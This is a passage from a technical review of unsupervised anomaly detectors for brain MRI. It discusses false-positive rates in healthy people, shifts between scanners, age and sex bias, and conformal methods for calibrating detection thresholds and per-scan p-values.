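which is higher than D exactly when p is greater than D/2. The best threshold is therefore the point at which the next voxels have a chance of about D/2 of being lesion. For a detector that peaks at a Dice score of 0.65, lowering the threshold pays as long as about a third of the newly flagged voxels are lesion. For one that peaks at 0.16, it pays until 92% of them are healthy.

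So tuning by Dice gives the weakest detectors the most permissive thresholds. Averaging over many patients blurs this effect but does not reverse it. The effect is probably one reason why Frotscher and colleagues found that methods that outlined lesions better tended to have lower false-positive rates in healthy people.

### How much healthy brain the detectors flagged

The table gives the share of voxels flagged in healthy volunteers on T1 scans, after a median filter over blocks of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels. The last two columns give the mean Dice score on 332 BraTS tumour patients at the same thresholds.

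| Method | Family | TCP | FCON, 3 T | FCON, 1.5 T | Dice, T1 tumours | Dice, T2 tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | reconstruction | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% | 0.264 | 0.645 |
| ANDi | reconstruction | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% | 0.232 | 0.425 |
| IterMask | reconstruction | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| RIAD | reconstruction | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 0.161 | 0.236 |
| PatchCore | features | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.8% | 0.321 | 0.372 |
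| FAE | features | 0.22% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| UniAD | features | 0.66% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.239 | 0.381 |
| RD | features | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 0.231 | 0.283 |

In a brain of 1,400 cm³, the false-positive rates for TCP correspond to volumes from about 0.4 cm³ for PatchCore to 116 cm³ for RIAD, which is more than the median BraTS tumour of 91.7 cm³. IterMask's rate on the 1.5-tesla scans corresponds to 224 cm³. These figures assume that the rates are fractions of brain volume. If the denominator also includes the empty background of each slice, the volumes would be about five times larger.

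A low false-positive rate does not by itself make a detector good, since one that flags nothing has a rate of zero. Disyre had nearly the lowest rate in every column, but its overlap with tumours on T1 scans was only 0.264. FAE did best on T1 tumours but flagged five to 17 times as much healthy tissue as Disyre. No method did best in every comparison. Across all the diseases and both scan types, the methods' best achievable Dice scores ranged from about 0.02, for IterMask on T2 scans of multiple sclerosis, to about 0.65, for Disyre on T2 scans of tumours.

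Lagogiannis and colleagues had found that feature-based methods did better. On T2 tumour scans, FAE and RD reached Dice scores of 0.52 and 0.50, against 0.40 for the best VAE reconstruction method. Some of them had also developed FAE. Frotscher and colleagues think that reconstruction methods have since overtaken feature-based ones. But RD scored only 0.283 in their test, so differences in preparation and tuning must account for part of the reversal.

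The same person's scans can also give very different results. IterMask flagged 1.7% of voxels on the T1 scans of the 92 TCP volunteers but 0.02% on their T2 scans, although its overlap with tumours in patients was similar on both scan types. The stroke and white-matter collections have no T2 scans, so the T2 threshold must have been tuned on the tumour and multiple sclerosis patients alone. This different mix of diseases may explain some of the gap, along with the different appearance of healthy tissue on T1 and T2.

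The benchmark reports averages over voxels, not the number of people with an alarm, but the spread between people gives some indication of it. In the men of the HCP Aging group, PatchCore flagged an average of 0.17% of voxels on T1 scans, with a standard deviation of 0.61%. In a 1,400 cm³ brain, that is a mean of 2.3 cm³ and a standard deviation of 8.5 cm³. Since the flagged volume can't be negative, a standard deviation that far above the mean implies that a few men must have had far more flagged than the average. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be about the same if 7% of the men had 34 cm³ flagged each and the rest had none.

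### Unfamiliar scanners

A scanner with a weaker magnet receives a weaker signal, so its images are usually noisier or less detailed. Six of the eight detectors flagged the most healthy tissue on the 1.5-tesla FCON scans. Frotscher and colleagues attribute this to lower image quality and to the small number of 1.5-tesla scans in the training set. Disyre and ANDi had higher rates at 3 tesla, but ANDi did so only after median filtering. Before filtering, it flagged 3.7% at 1.5 tesla and 2.8% at 3 tesla, and the filter removed most of both.

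Magnet strength may not be the cause, or may not be the only one. The 1.5-tesla scans came from Munich, Oulu and Orangeburg, and the 3-tesla scans came from Atlanta, Palo Alto and Ann Arbor, so the two groups also differ in volunteers, scanner models and settings. Comparing the same people on both kinds of scanner would isolate the effect of the magnet.

Frotscher and colleagues describe feature-based methods as more robust to a change of scanner. Their evidence is from ATLAS, a dataset of stroke patients, whose scans they split by whether the training set had included the scanner. Disyre's Dice score fell from 0.432 on the familiar scanners to 0.384 on the unfamiliar ones, and ANDi's fell from 0.281 to 0.209. The score of PatchCore, a feature-based method, stayed at about 0.15. Disyre and ANDi still scored lower on the unfamiliar scanners when the researchers compared patients with strokes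 of similar size.

But PatchCore scored low even on familiar scanners, and Disyre scored higher than that on unfamiliar ones. The results from healthy volunteers are also evidence against the claim. From TCP to the 1.5-tesla FCON scans, PatchCore's false-positive rate rose almost sixtyfold, and those of FAE and RD rose about sixfold. Disyre's doubled, and ANDi's rose by a quarter. A detector can keep the same overlap with lesions on a new scanner while flagging far more healthy tissue.

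### Scanner or lesion?

Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, asked whether a detector's score can distinguish an unfamiliar scanner from a lesion. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) They trained a VAE on T2 slices from 653 healthy people in CamCAN and scored each new slice by its average reconstruction error. For each kind of unusual slice, they used AUROC to measure how often its error was higher than that of a healthy CamCAN slice the model had not trained on.

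| Slices compared with ordinary healthy CamCAN slices | AUROC of the average error |
|---|---|
| CamCAN slices with an artificial bright lesion | 0.87 |
| BraTS slices without a tumour | 0.84 |
| BraTS slices with a tumour | 0.92 |

A change of source raised the error almost as reliably as an artificial lesion did. The BraTS slices come from tumour patients, so displaced tissue may account for some of the 0.84. Still, a high error on a slice from another hospital could come from either a lesion or the change of source.

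Heer and colleagues tried to even out the images beforehand with histogram matching, which adjusts a scan's brightness values until their distribution resembles that of a reference scan. This raised the Dice score for overlap with tumours slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. The figure for tumour-free slices went from 0.84 to 0.85.

They also tried to use the shape of the error. A lesion should concentrate the error in one place, while a change of scanner should spread it over the whole brain. If r_j is pixel j's share of the total error in a slice with n brain pixels, the entropy

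H = −Σ r_j log r_j / log n

is 1 when every pixel has the same error and 0 when a single pixel has all of it. It's a sensible idea, but it didn't work. For telling slices with a tumour from slices without one, entropy had an AUROC of 0.65, against 0.72 for the plain average error. One explanation is that healthy folds and borders already concentrate the error in a VAE's reconstruction, so a scanner change need not look evenly spread.

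A score based on disagreement among several trained models was the best at spotting unfamiliar slices, with an AUROC of 0.91, but it was poor at finding tumours (0.62). Heer and colleagues suggest using it as a filter to pick out unfamiliar scans before the detector runs. In a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, the filter would avoid many false alarms by rejecting many scans.

A threshold set from an acceptable false-positive rate can still flag too many healthy voxels on a new scanner. Heer and colleagues set thresholds this way for their own pixel-level results, using healthy training scans. Suppose again that healthy errors follow an exponential distribution. A threshold at 4.6 times the average error flags 1% of healthy voxels. If a new scanner doubles every error, the same threshold is 2.3 times the new average and flags 10%.

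### Older people and men

In the HCP Aging group, false-positive rates rose with age for all eight methods. Frotscher and colleagues attribute this to normal ageing changes that the detectors wrongly flag as disease. The training set included people up to age 89, but almost 60% of its scans came from the two HCP collections of children and young adults. Some of the extra alarms may also mark the white-matter spots that are common in older people.

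The researchers report a statistically significant rank correlation between age and false-positive rate, but in a group of 725 people a correlation as weak as 0.07 would be significant, so it is unclear how steeply the rate rises with age. Among the BraTS patients, age had no significant effect on the Dice score for any method except UniAD, so a study that tested only on patients would have missed the rise in false positives with age.

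Every method also flagged more healthy tissue in men than in women. Frotscher and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table shows the results for the T1 scans.

| Method | Men | Women | Cohen's d | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAE | 1.05% | 0.60% | 0.77 | 1.8 |
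| RIAD | 14.1% | 12.5% | 0.58 | 1.1 |
| UniAD | 4.95% | 3.16% | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| RD | 2.20% | 1.24% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| ANDi | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| IterMask | 0.49% | 0.33% | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Disyre | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| PatchCore | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The last column weakens Frotscher and colleagues' conclusion, based on the small values of d for Disyre and ANDi, that the most accurate methods were also among the fairest. PatchCore has the smallest d, yet it flagged 50% more tissue in men than in women, while RIAD, with a d of 0.58, flagged only 13% more. PatchCore's d is small because its rates vary widely from person to person, and d divides by that variation. On T2 scans Disyre flagged 57% more tissue in men, although its d was only 0.17. Disyre's absolute gap is tiny, about half a cubic centimetre on T1, and that matters more to a radiologist than either ratio.

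The benchmark doesn't explain why men's brains score higher. Men have larger brains on average, and preprocessing rotated and shifted each brain without rescaling it, so the size difference remained. An earlier experiment suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, trained a VAE on 434 scans of healthy white women from one manufacturer's scanners and tested it on people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Men had higher errors than women even where the two groups overlapped in age and brain volume. The Tübingen detectors showed a gap even though, unlike this VAE, they had trained on both sexes.

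The same experiment shows how much a mismatched comparison can inflate a detector's score. Between healthy women and women with Alzheimer's disease, the VAE had an AUROC of 0.646. When Bercea and colleagues compared the healthy women with men who had the disease, it rose to 0.867. Between healthy women and healthy men it was 0.617, so much of the VAE's apparent ability to detect disease in men came from differences between the sexes.

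### Ninety-two scans or three thousand

To test whether more healthy training scans would reduce any false alarms caused by unfamiliar scanners and older brains, Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on 3% of the T1 training set, again 92 scans. They measured Dice on the validation patients and false positives on TCP, leaving out RIAD because its training was unstable. Most of the others performed almost as well as with the full set. The exceptions were UniAD on both measures and IterMask on false positives.

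The comparison is not very informative for PatchCore, because its store held only 92 scans in the main experiment too. For the remaining four methods (ANDi, Disyre, FAE and RD), about thirty times as much data made hardly any difference.

Frotscher and colleagues infer that performance is limited by the algorithms rather than the number of scans. They argue that healthy scans alone cannot teach a model which deviations from normal are clinically important, and that faint lesions can look like ordinary variation. Many of the detectors also reached their best validation score before training had converged, so further training on healthy brains didn't make them better at finding lesions. *PathoSCOPE* (Chin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) supports this inference. It describes a detector that needs as few as two healthy samples and reports better results on BraTS than other unsupervised methods.

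For false alarms, the experiment does not fully support this inference. TCP is the healthy group most like the training data, and the researchers did not repeat the test on FCON or HCP Aging, where false positives were a bigger problem for most methods. The experiment shows that more scans of the same kinds add little on familiar scanners, but not whether a few hundred scans from 1.5-tesla machines, or from people over 70, would reduce false alarms in those groups.

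### A separate threshold for each group

Frotscher and colleagues propose several changes that they did not test. One is to set thresholds according to the scanner, the scanning protocol or the patient's age and sex. The others are to adjust scans to remove differences between scanners, adapt the model to each new site, and design a measure of deviation specifically for brain anatomy.

A scanner-specific threshold can correct a detector whose errors all shift by the same amount, but it can't help if the new scanner makes healthy and diseased brains harder to tell apart. Bercea and colleagues found both cases when they compared women with and without Alzheimer's disease. On GE scanners, which the model had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.646, the same as on the familiar scanners, so a new threshold would be enough. On Philips scanners it fell to 0.547, and no threshold could recover the loss,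 because AUROC already covers every possible threshold.

When thresholds are set by age and sex, equal false-alarm rates and equal chances of detection are both reasonable aims, but a single threshold per group will not generally achieve both. To bring FAE's false-alarm rate in men down to the rate in women, an operator would have to raise the men's threshold until it flagged about 40% less healthy tissue, and some faint tumours in men would then go unflagged too. The problem is worse for older people, who have more of the most common malignant brain tumours, and in whom a higher threshold would also miss white-matter spots and small strokes.

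Healthy scans are also in short supply. PatchCore's rate for men has a mean of 0.17% and a standard deviation of 0.61%, so with 50 healthy men the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.09 percentage points, about half the mean itself. Six scanners, two sexes and four age bands make 48 groups, and 50 people in each would require 2,400 healthy volunteers, nearly as many as in the whole T1 training set. A new scanner would need its own volunteers. Hospitals mostly scan people with symptoms, as Chin and colleagues point out, and privacy rules make it hard to pool healthy scans from elsewhere. Using a hospital's routine scans instead would let undiagnosed disease into the group that defines normal, which would raise the threshold and hide the same disease in later patients.

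## The MIRTO study: thresholds fixed in advance and a limit on false positives per scan

Even with a separate threshold for every scanner and age group, a false-positive rate averaged over many people can be low while the detector flags a great deal of healthy tissue in a few of them. In *MIRTO*, published in October 2026, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee recorded the false-positive volume for each scan. They set each detector's threshold using one group of tumour patients and applied it unchanged to another. They then tried a calibration method that limits the chance of a large false-positive volume in the next scan.

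### Four detectors and an allowed volume

The four detectors were trained on healthy T2 scans from two London hospitals in the IXI collection. One is cDDPM, the conditioned diffusion model described earlier. UCCD is a similar diffusion model, but its extra encoder is trained to leave signs of abnormality out of the code for each slice. REFLECT turns a slice into a coarse grid of numbers, which a second network moves towards healthy values in a single step. That network was trained on healthy slices with artificial damage. AnomalyDINO works like PatchCore, using stored features from 50 healthy scans.

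Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee split 336 patients from BraTS 2020 at random into 24 for validation and 312 for testing, and chose each detector's thresholds using only the validation patients. They set a limit of 5, 10, 20 or 40 cm³ on the mean false-positive volume per patient. Among the thresholds that stayed within the limit, they kept those with a lesion detection rate within 3 percentage points of the highest, then chose the one with the highest mean Dice score.

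The files listed the wrong voxel volumes, 1.166 mm³ for UCCD and 0.604 mm³ for cDDPM. Had the researchers used these values, a nominal 20 cm³ would have been 17.2 cm³ for UCCD and 33.1 cm³ for cDDPM. At one stage they also read the cDDPM maps with the axes in the wrong order, which cut the voxel AUROC from 0.873 to 0.583. The slice-level AUROC fell by only 0.11, because swapping a slice's rows and columns doesn't change whether it contains a tumour. They corrected both errors before calculating the results below.

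### What an allowance of 20 cm³ produced

The table shows the false-positive volumes (in cm³) in the 312 test patients at the thresholds chosen for a mean of at most 20 cm³.

| Detector | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum | Patients above 20 cm³ | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 16.3 | 8.6 | 37.2 | 604 | 15.7% | 0.497 |
| UCCD | 18.9 | 8.9 | 64.0 | 307 | 29.8% | 0.539 |
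| cDDPM | 12.9 | 3.0 | 57.1 | 221 | 21.5% | 0.519 |
| AnomalyDINO | 17.5 | 10.1 | 60.1 | 210 | 27.2% | 0.166 |

On average, every detector stayed within its false-positive limit. But each flagged more than 20 cm³ of non-tumour tissue in 49 to 93 of the 312 patients, depending on the detector, and more than 200 cm³, over twice the median tumour volume, in at least one patient. In the worst case, REFLECT flagged 604 cm³, about 43% of a 1,400 cm³ brain.

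A mean hides extreme scans because it averages them over all patients. The patient with 604 cm³ adds only 1.9 cm³ to the mean of 312 people. The mean also doesn't rank the detectors by how often they exceed the limit, since cDDPM had the lowest mean but exceeded 20 cm³ in more patients than REFLECT did.

Extreme scans also make a small validation set unreliable, because whether it includes one is a matter of chance. If the 24 patients had included one like REFLECT's worst, that scan alone would have added 25 cm³ to the validation mean, more than the entire allowance, and the researchers would have had to choose a stricter threshold for everyone.

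The mismatch between the allowance and the volume flagged can also distort comparisons. At the preset thresholds, UCCD's Dice was 0.020 higher than cDDPM's, a statistically significant difference, but UCCD flagged 18.9 cm³ of false positives and cDDPM 12.9 cm³. When Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee compared the two at the same mean false-positive volume, the difference was −0.001. The size of the allowance affects comparisons too. REFLECT scored 0.241 against UCCD's 0.441 at 5 cm³, but the two were nearly equal at 40 cm³ (0.554 and 0.551).

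Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tried a clean-up rule that keeps a flagged cluster only if part of it scores well above the threshold, and then keeps only the most prominent cluster. At the same thresholds, the mean flagged volume fell from 18.9 to 7.8 cm³ for UCCD and from 12.9 to 3.6 cm³ for cDDPM. Like the filters described earlier, the rule lost small lesions. Even before the clean-up, the three reconstruction detectors found at most 12 of the 165 lesions smaller than about 17 cm³, against more than 90% of the larger ones. Afterwards, REFLECT found none of the small ones.

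### The brightness baselines

Since simple brightness thresholds had beaten learned detectors in earlier studies, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee included them as rivals. They scored each voxel by

z = (I − μ) / σ

where I is its brightness and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness over that patient's brain. They chose the threshold in the same way as for the detectors. At the 20 cm³ allowance, thresholding the T2 scans gave a Dice score of 0.085, far below the three reconstruction detectors and about half of AnomalyDINO's 0.166. Thresholding FLAIR gave 0.324, nearly twice AnomalyDINO's score but still well short of the other three.

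The comparison with FLAIR is unequal because the detectors were given only T2 images. Even so, FLAIR brightness ranked voxels within a patient better than any of the four detectors, with a mean per-patient voxel AUROC 0.018 higher than that of REFLECT, the best of them. When the researchers pooled the voxels of all patients, REFLECT led by 0.071. They suggest that brightness scores are not on the same scale from one patient to the next, so no single threshold suits every patient.

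A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a brain has one uniform brightness, apart from a uniformly brighter tumour that fills a fraction f of it. The tumour's score is then

z = √((1 − f) / f)

however bright the tumour is. It is 4.4 for a tumour filling 5% of the brain and 2.0 for one filling 20%, because a large tumour raises the mean and the standard deviation that its own voxels must exceed. A threshold of 3 would flag all of the smaller tumour and none of the larger, although the AUROC within each patient is a perfect 1.

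### A limit for the next scan

An allowance on the mean offers little assurance about any one patient. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore applied a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which chooses a threshold so that the expected value of a user-defined loss on the next case is at most α. They set the loss to 1 if the scan's false-positive volume exceeded its limit b, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability that the next scan exceeds the limit, so α = 0.10 means a chance of at most 10%.

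The method needs n calibration scans with the tumours outlined, and here these were the 24 validation patients. Let R(τ) be the share of them that exceed the limit at threshold τ. The rule is to take the lowest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

If k calibration scans exceed the limit, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new scan as if it were certain to exceed the limit.

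With n = 24 and α = 0.10, the condition is (k + 1)/25 ≤ 0.10, so k can be at most 1. Each of the 24 patients has a critical threshold, the lowest at which that patient's false-positive volume is within 20 cm³. A patient exceeds the limit at every threshold below their critical threshold. Only one patient may exceed the limit, so the rule selects the second-largest critical threshold.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient and the other 24 by critical threshold, from largest to smallest. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others in advance, that patient is equally likely to take any of the 25 places. The new scan exceeds the limit only if its critical threshold is larger than the second-largest of the other 24, which puts it in first or second place. The probability of that is 2/25, or 8%. The more obvious rule would let two of the 24 exceed the limit, because 2/24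 is below 10%, but the new scan's probability of exceeding it would then be 3/25, or 12%.

This argument relies on two conditions. The first is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration scans and the new scan together would not change their joint distribution. Scans of patients drawn independently from the same population satisfy it. The second is that raising the threshold must never increase the loss. False-positive volume satisfies this because a higher threshold can only remove voxels from the flagged region. The original paper gives a counterexample for losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum.

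That condition rules out some natural limits. A radiologist might prefer to cap the share of the flagged region that is false, but this share can rise with the threshold, because a higher threshold can remove true tumour faster than falsely flagged tissue. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) avoids the problem by dividing the number of remaining false pixels by the size of the original mask, which does not change with the threshold.

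### The result and its price

At α = 0.10, every detector stayed below 10% on the 312 test patients.

| Detector | Above 20 cm³, threshold set by the mean | Above 20 cm³, conformal threshold | Dice, threshold set by the mean | Dice, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 15.7% | 7.4% | 0.497 | 0.444 |
| UCCD | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0.539 | 0.466 |
| cDDPM | 21.5% | 3.2% | 0.519 | 0.403 |
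| AnomalyDINO | 27.2% | 3.8% | 0.166 | 0.083 |

The price was between 0.053 and 0.116 in Dice. The largest absolute loss was cDDPM's, but AnomalyDINO lost half of its already low score.

A stricter target reduces segmentation accuracy much more. At α = 0.05 the condition becomes (k + 1)/25 ≤ 0.05, so no calibration patient may exceed the limit. The threshold is then the largest of the 24 critical thresholds, which means it is determined by the single worst patient. For REFLECT this threshold was 0.989 on a scale that ends at 1. The detector flagged an average of 0.6 cm³ of non-tumour tissue, and its Dice score was 0.040. With 24 patients, the rule has no solution below α = 0.04, because even k = 0 gives 1/25 = 0.04.

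Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested 128 combinations of detector, volume limit and calibration rule. The share of test patients above the limit did not exceed its target in any of them. But all 128 used the same 24 calibration patients, so they count as far fewer than 128 independent tests.

Mossina and Friedrich found a similar drawback with a network trained on bowel images with outlined polyps. They used 250 calibration images and required, with 90% confidence, that false pixels make up no more than a chosen share of the original mask. With that share set at 1%, the uncalibrated masks met the requirement in 16.5% of test images, and the masks with a calibrated threshold met it in 92.6%. The calibrated masks kept only 53% of the original area on average. In one example, only false positives remained, because the limit doesn't require the mask to keep any true tissue.

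### Why three calibration sets in ten fail

The 8% figure is an average. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) averages over the calibration scans as well as the new scan. A hospital calibrates once and then keeps the threshold, so it needs to know the rate for its own calibration set.

Roughly three calibration sets in ten would give a threshold at which more than 10% of future scans exceed the limit. This happens when the chosen threshold falls below the value that 10% of all patients exceed. Because the chosen threshold is the second-largest of 24, it falls below that value when at most one of the 24 calibration patients belongs to the top 10%. The chance that none does is 0.9²⁴, about 8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 24 × 0.1 × 0.9²³, about 21%, which gives a total of 29%.

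To check this, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee drew 1,000 calibration sets for each detector from the 312 test patients, testing on the remaining patients each time. With 24 calibration patients, the mean share of remaining patients above the limit was between 7.8% and 8.2% across detectors, and between 69.5% and 71.2% of the sets met the target. In the worst 2.5% of sets, more than a fifth of the remaining patients exceeded the limit.

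Using more calibration patients narrows the spread of results between calibration sets but doesn't make a set less likely to miss the target. With 100 patients, the rule allows nine to exceed the limit, which brings the average share of later patients over the limit to 9.9%, just under the target. About 45% of these sets still miss the target. In the worst 2.5% of sets, about 17% or more of later patients exceed the limit, compared with about 21% for sets of 24.

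To obtain a guarantee for the particular calibration set, the researchers used a stricter rule, risk-controlling prediction sets, which requires 90% confidence that the true share of patients above the limit is no more than α. For a 10% target, if the true share were 10%, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no exceedances among 24 patients and a 29% chance of seeing one or none. Only the 8% chance is below the required 10%, so the rule permits no exceedances. It therefore selects the same threshold as the α = 0.05 rule above, with the same collapse in REFLECT's Dice score. A 5% target cannot be met with 24 patients, because zero exceedances would occur 29% of the time if the true share were 5%; at least 45 patients are needed. With 100 patients and a 10% target, the stricter rule allows five exceedances, while conformal risk control allows nine.

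### A p-value for a whole scan

Calibrating false-positive volume on tumour patients requires tumour outlines to separate flagged tumour from flagged healthy tissue. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also tried calibrating without outlines by limiting the total flagged volume to 20 cm³. Because most of the tumours were far larger than that, the thresholds became so strict that no detector's Dice score exceeded 0.10. Healthy calibration scans need no outlines, because everything flagged in a healthy person is a false positive.

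This allows a simpler guarantee for screening. Give every scan a single score s, such as the total flagged volume at a fixed threshold or the highest smoothed error in the brain. Choose the score without looking at the calibration scans. Then score n healthy scans and one new scan, and calculate

p = (1 + number of healthy calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) analyses numbers of this kind, called conformal p-values. The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument. If the new person is healthy and exchangeable with the calibration group, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It is among the top k with probability k/(n + 1), or less if there are ties, because a tie counts against an alarm. So if the operator raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, at most a fraction α of healthy people will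 trigger one. For example, if one of 24 healthy scans scores higher than the new scan, p is 2/25, or 0.08.

With n healthy scans, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new scan scores higher than every healthy one. A p of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 healthy scans. One of the healthy groups in the Tübingen benchmark had 92 scans, which gives a minimum p of 0.011, however large the tumour. The benchmark's largest healthy group from a single scanner had 725 people, which gives a minimum p of 0.0014.

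The calibration scans must come from different people. Slices from one brain resemble each other, so 999 slices from seven or eight volunteers are much closer to eight independent scans than to 999. With exactly 999 scans, one unusual person can also prevent every alarm at the 0.001 threshold. If an undiagnosed tumour gives one calibration scan the highest score, any patient with a lower score has a p-value of at least 0.002.

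This guarantee again holds only on average. If the detector raises an alarm only for scores above the highest of 999 healthy scores, the true false-alarm rate averages 0.1% over many possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 0.1% for 37% of them and 0.2% for about one in seven. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that users with "unlucky" calibration sets may get systematically invalid results. It also shows that patients compared with the same healthy scans have dependent p-values, which undermines some standard ways of combining them. The paper develops stricter p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the calibration set in hand.

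Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculated how many normal images such a stricter guarantee takes. Suppose again that an alarm requires a score above the highest of n normal ones. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all n normal scores fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

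n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Healthy scans needed, guarantee on average | Healthy scans needed, 95% confidence in the set at hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The stricter guarantee takes about three times as many scans and can still fail. Deng calibrated two detectors on 150 photographs of flawless magnetic tiles for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, using three random splits of the data for each. In five of the six runs, the rate on other flawless tiles was between 4.8% and 9.2%, and in the sixth it was 12.3%.

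Deng's detectors raised an alarm on only about 37% of the defective tiles. None of these guarantees requires a detector to find anything. Giving each scan a random score would also satisfy the formula for p, but it would raise an alarm for at most 0.1% of people with a tumour, the same limit as for healthy people. A p-value for a whole scan also doesn't show where the abnormality is, so a radiologist cannot use it to judge whether a particular flagged region is real.

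### Tumour patients are not healthy people

MIRTO split a single collection at random into two groups, so exchangeability held almost by construction. All 336 people had a tumour, so the measured 3.2% to 9.6% is the share of tumour patients with more than 20 cm³ flagged outside the tumour. It is not an estimate of how often this would happen in healthy people.

The rate in healthy people could be lower, because they have no tissue displaced by a tumour for the detector to flag. It could also be much higher, because the study rescaled each anomaly map to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a patient's largest error, inside the tumour, is 0.5. REFLECT's threshold of 0.785 then corresponds to an error of 0.39. If a healthy person's largest error is 0.2, at the edge of a fold, the same threshold corresponds to an error of 0.16 and could flag many other folds.

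*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns about this kind of mismatch. The guarantee fails if the mix of diagnoses changes between calibration and use, even if the scanners stay the same. A limit calibrated on patients with gliomas would need recalibration on healthy people before use in screening.

### A new scanner

A new scanner breaks exchangeability because its images come from a different distribution. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 999 healthy people, none of whom has more than 30 cm³ flagged. It then buys a scanner that produces noisier images, and the detector flags 30 cm³ more in everyone. Any healthy person who would have had some tissue flagged on the old scanner would now score higher than everyone in the calibration group and receive p = 0.001. The guarantee would no longer hold, even though the p-values were calculated correctly. A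 shift of 30 cm³ is plausible, since IterMask's average false-positive volume in the Tübingen benchmark rose by about 200 cm³ between two groups of healthy people on different scanners.

The problem can be detected only by looking at many p-values together. Among healthy people on the original scanner, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth below 0.1. Since few people in a screening programme have a tumour, a sudden excess of small p-values after an equipment change suggests that the scanner is the cause.

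*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for modelling brain networks, lists magnet strength, manufacturers' pulse sequences and differences between patient populations as reasons why exchangeability fails when brain scans come from several centres. One remedy that it recommends is to weight the calibration scans. Each scan's weight is the probability of such a scan at the new site divided by its probability at the old one, and the p-value becomes

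p = (w_new + total weight of the healthy scans that score at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all healthy scans)

If all the weights are 1, this is the earlier formula. Suppose 100 of the 999 healthy people are over 70, but half of the people at the new site are. Scans of people over 70 then get a weight of about 5, and the others a weight of about 0.56. This corrects for the difference in age, provided the groups don't differ in any other way. But the smallest possible p for someone over 70 rises from 0.001 to about 0.005, because it now depends mostly on those 100 people. If the new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, the method fails because there are no similar scans to weight more heavily.

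The review also recommends calibrating each group separately, so that a good average doesn't hide a high false-alarm rate in a small group. With six scanners, two sexes and four age bands, as in the earlier example, there are 48 groups. Calibrating all of them would require 47,952 healthy volunteers for a smallest possible p of 0.001, or 4,752 for 0.01.

The most direct remedy is to collect new calibration scans on the new scanner. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* includes a test of this on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The guarantee failed on images from an unfamiliar source, and recalibrating on 1,000 images from that source restored it. For factories, Deng recommends considering recalibration after any change to the detector, camera, lighting or materials, or when the scores of normal items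 start to drift. Equivalent changes in a hospital would include a new pulse sequence or a software update, and recalibrating after each one would take at least 999 new scans of healthy people for p = 0.001.

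## The VAE-AD Test: a p-value for a flagged region

Miwa and colleagues designed the VAE-AD Test (AD stands for anomaly detection) to give a p-value for the flagged region rather than the whole scan. Its inputs are the image, the trained network and an estimate of how noisy such images are, so it doesn't need a large bank of healthy scans to rank a new scan against.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and type I error

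Every statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an exact statement that there is no effect. For a coin, it could be that heads and tails are equally likely. The researcher computes a number from the data, the test statistic, and works out how it would vary if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If ten tosses give nine heads, the results at least as extreme are nine or ten heads and nine or ten tails. A fair coin produces one of these with probability 22/1,024, so p is 0.021.

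Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error. A researcher who rejects whenever p ≤ α makes this error in at most a fraction α of the cases where the null hypothesis is true, or 5% for the common choice α = 0.05. When the null hypothesis is false, rejecting it is correct whatever made it false, so a small p-value in a test of whether a coin is fair doesn't show whether a cheat altered the coin or it was badly minted.

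### Selection bias in a single number

The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis before looking at the data. An anomaly detector breaks this assumption because it picks a region for looking odd, and a test on the same image will then tend to confirm that it does. Statisticians call this selection bias, or double dipping.

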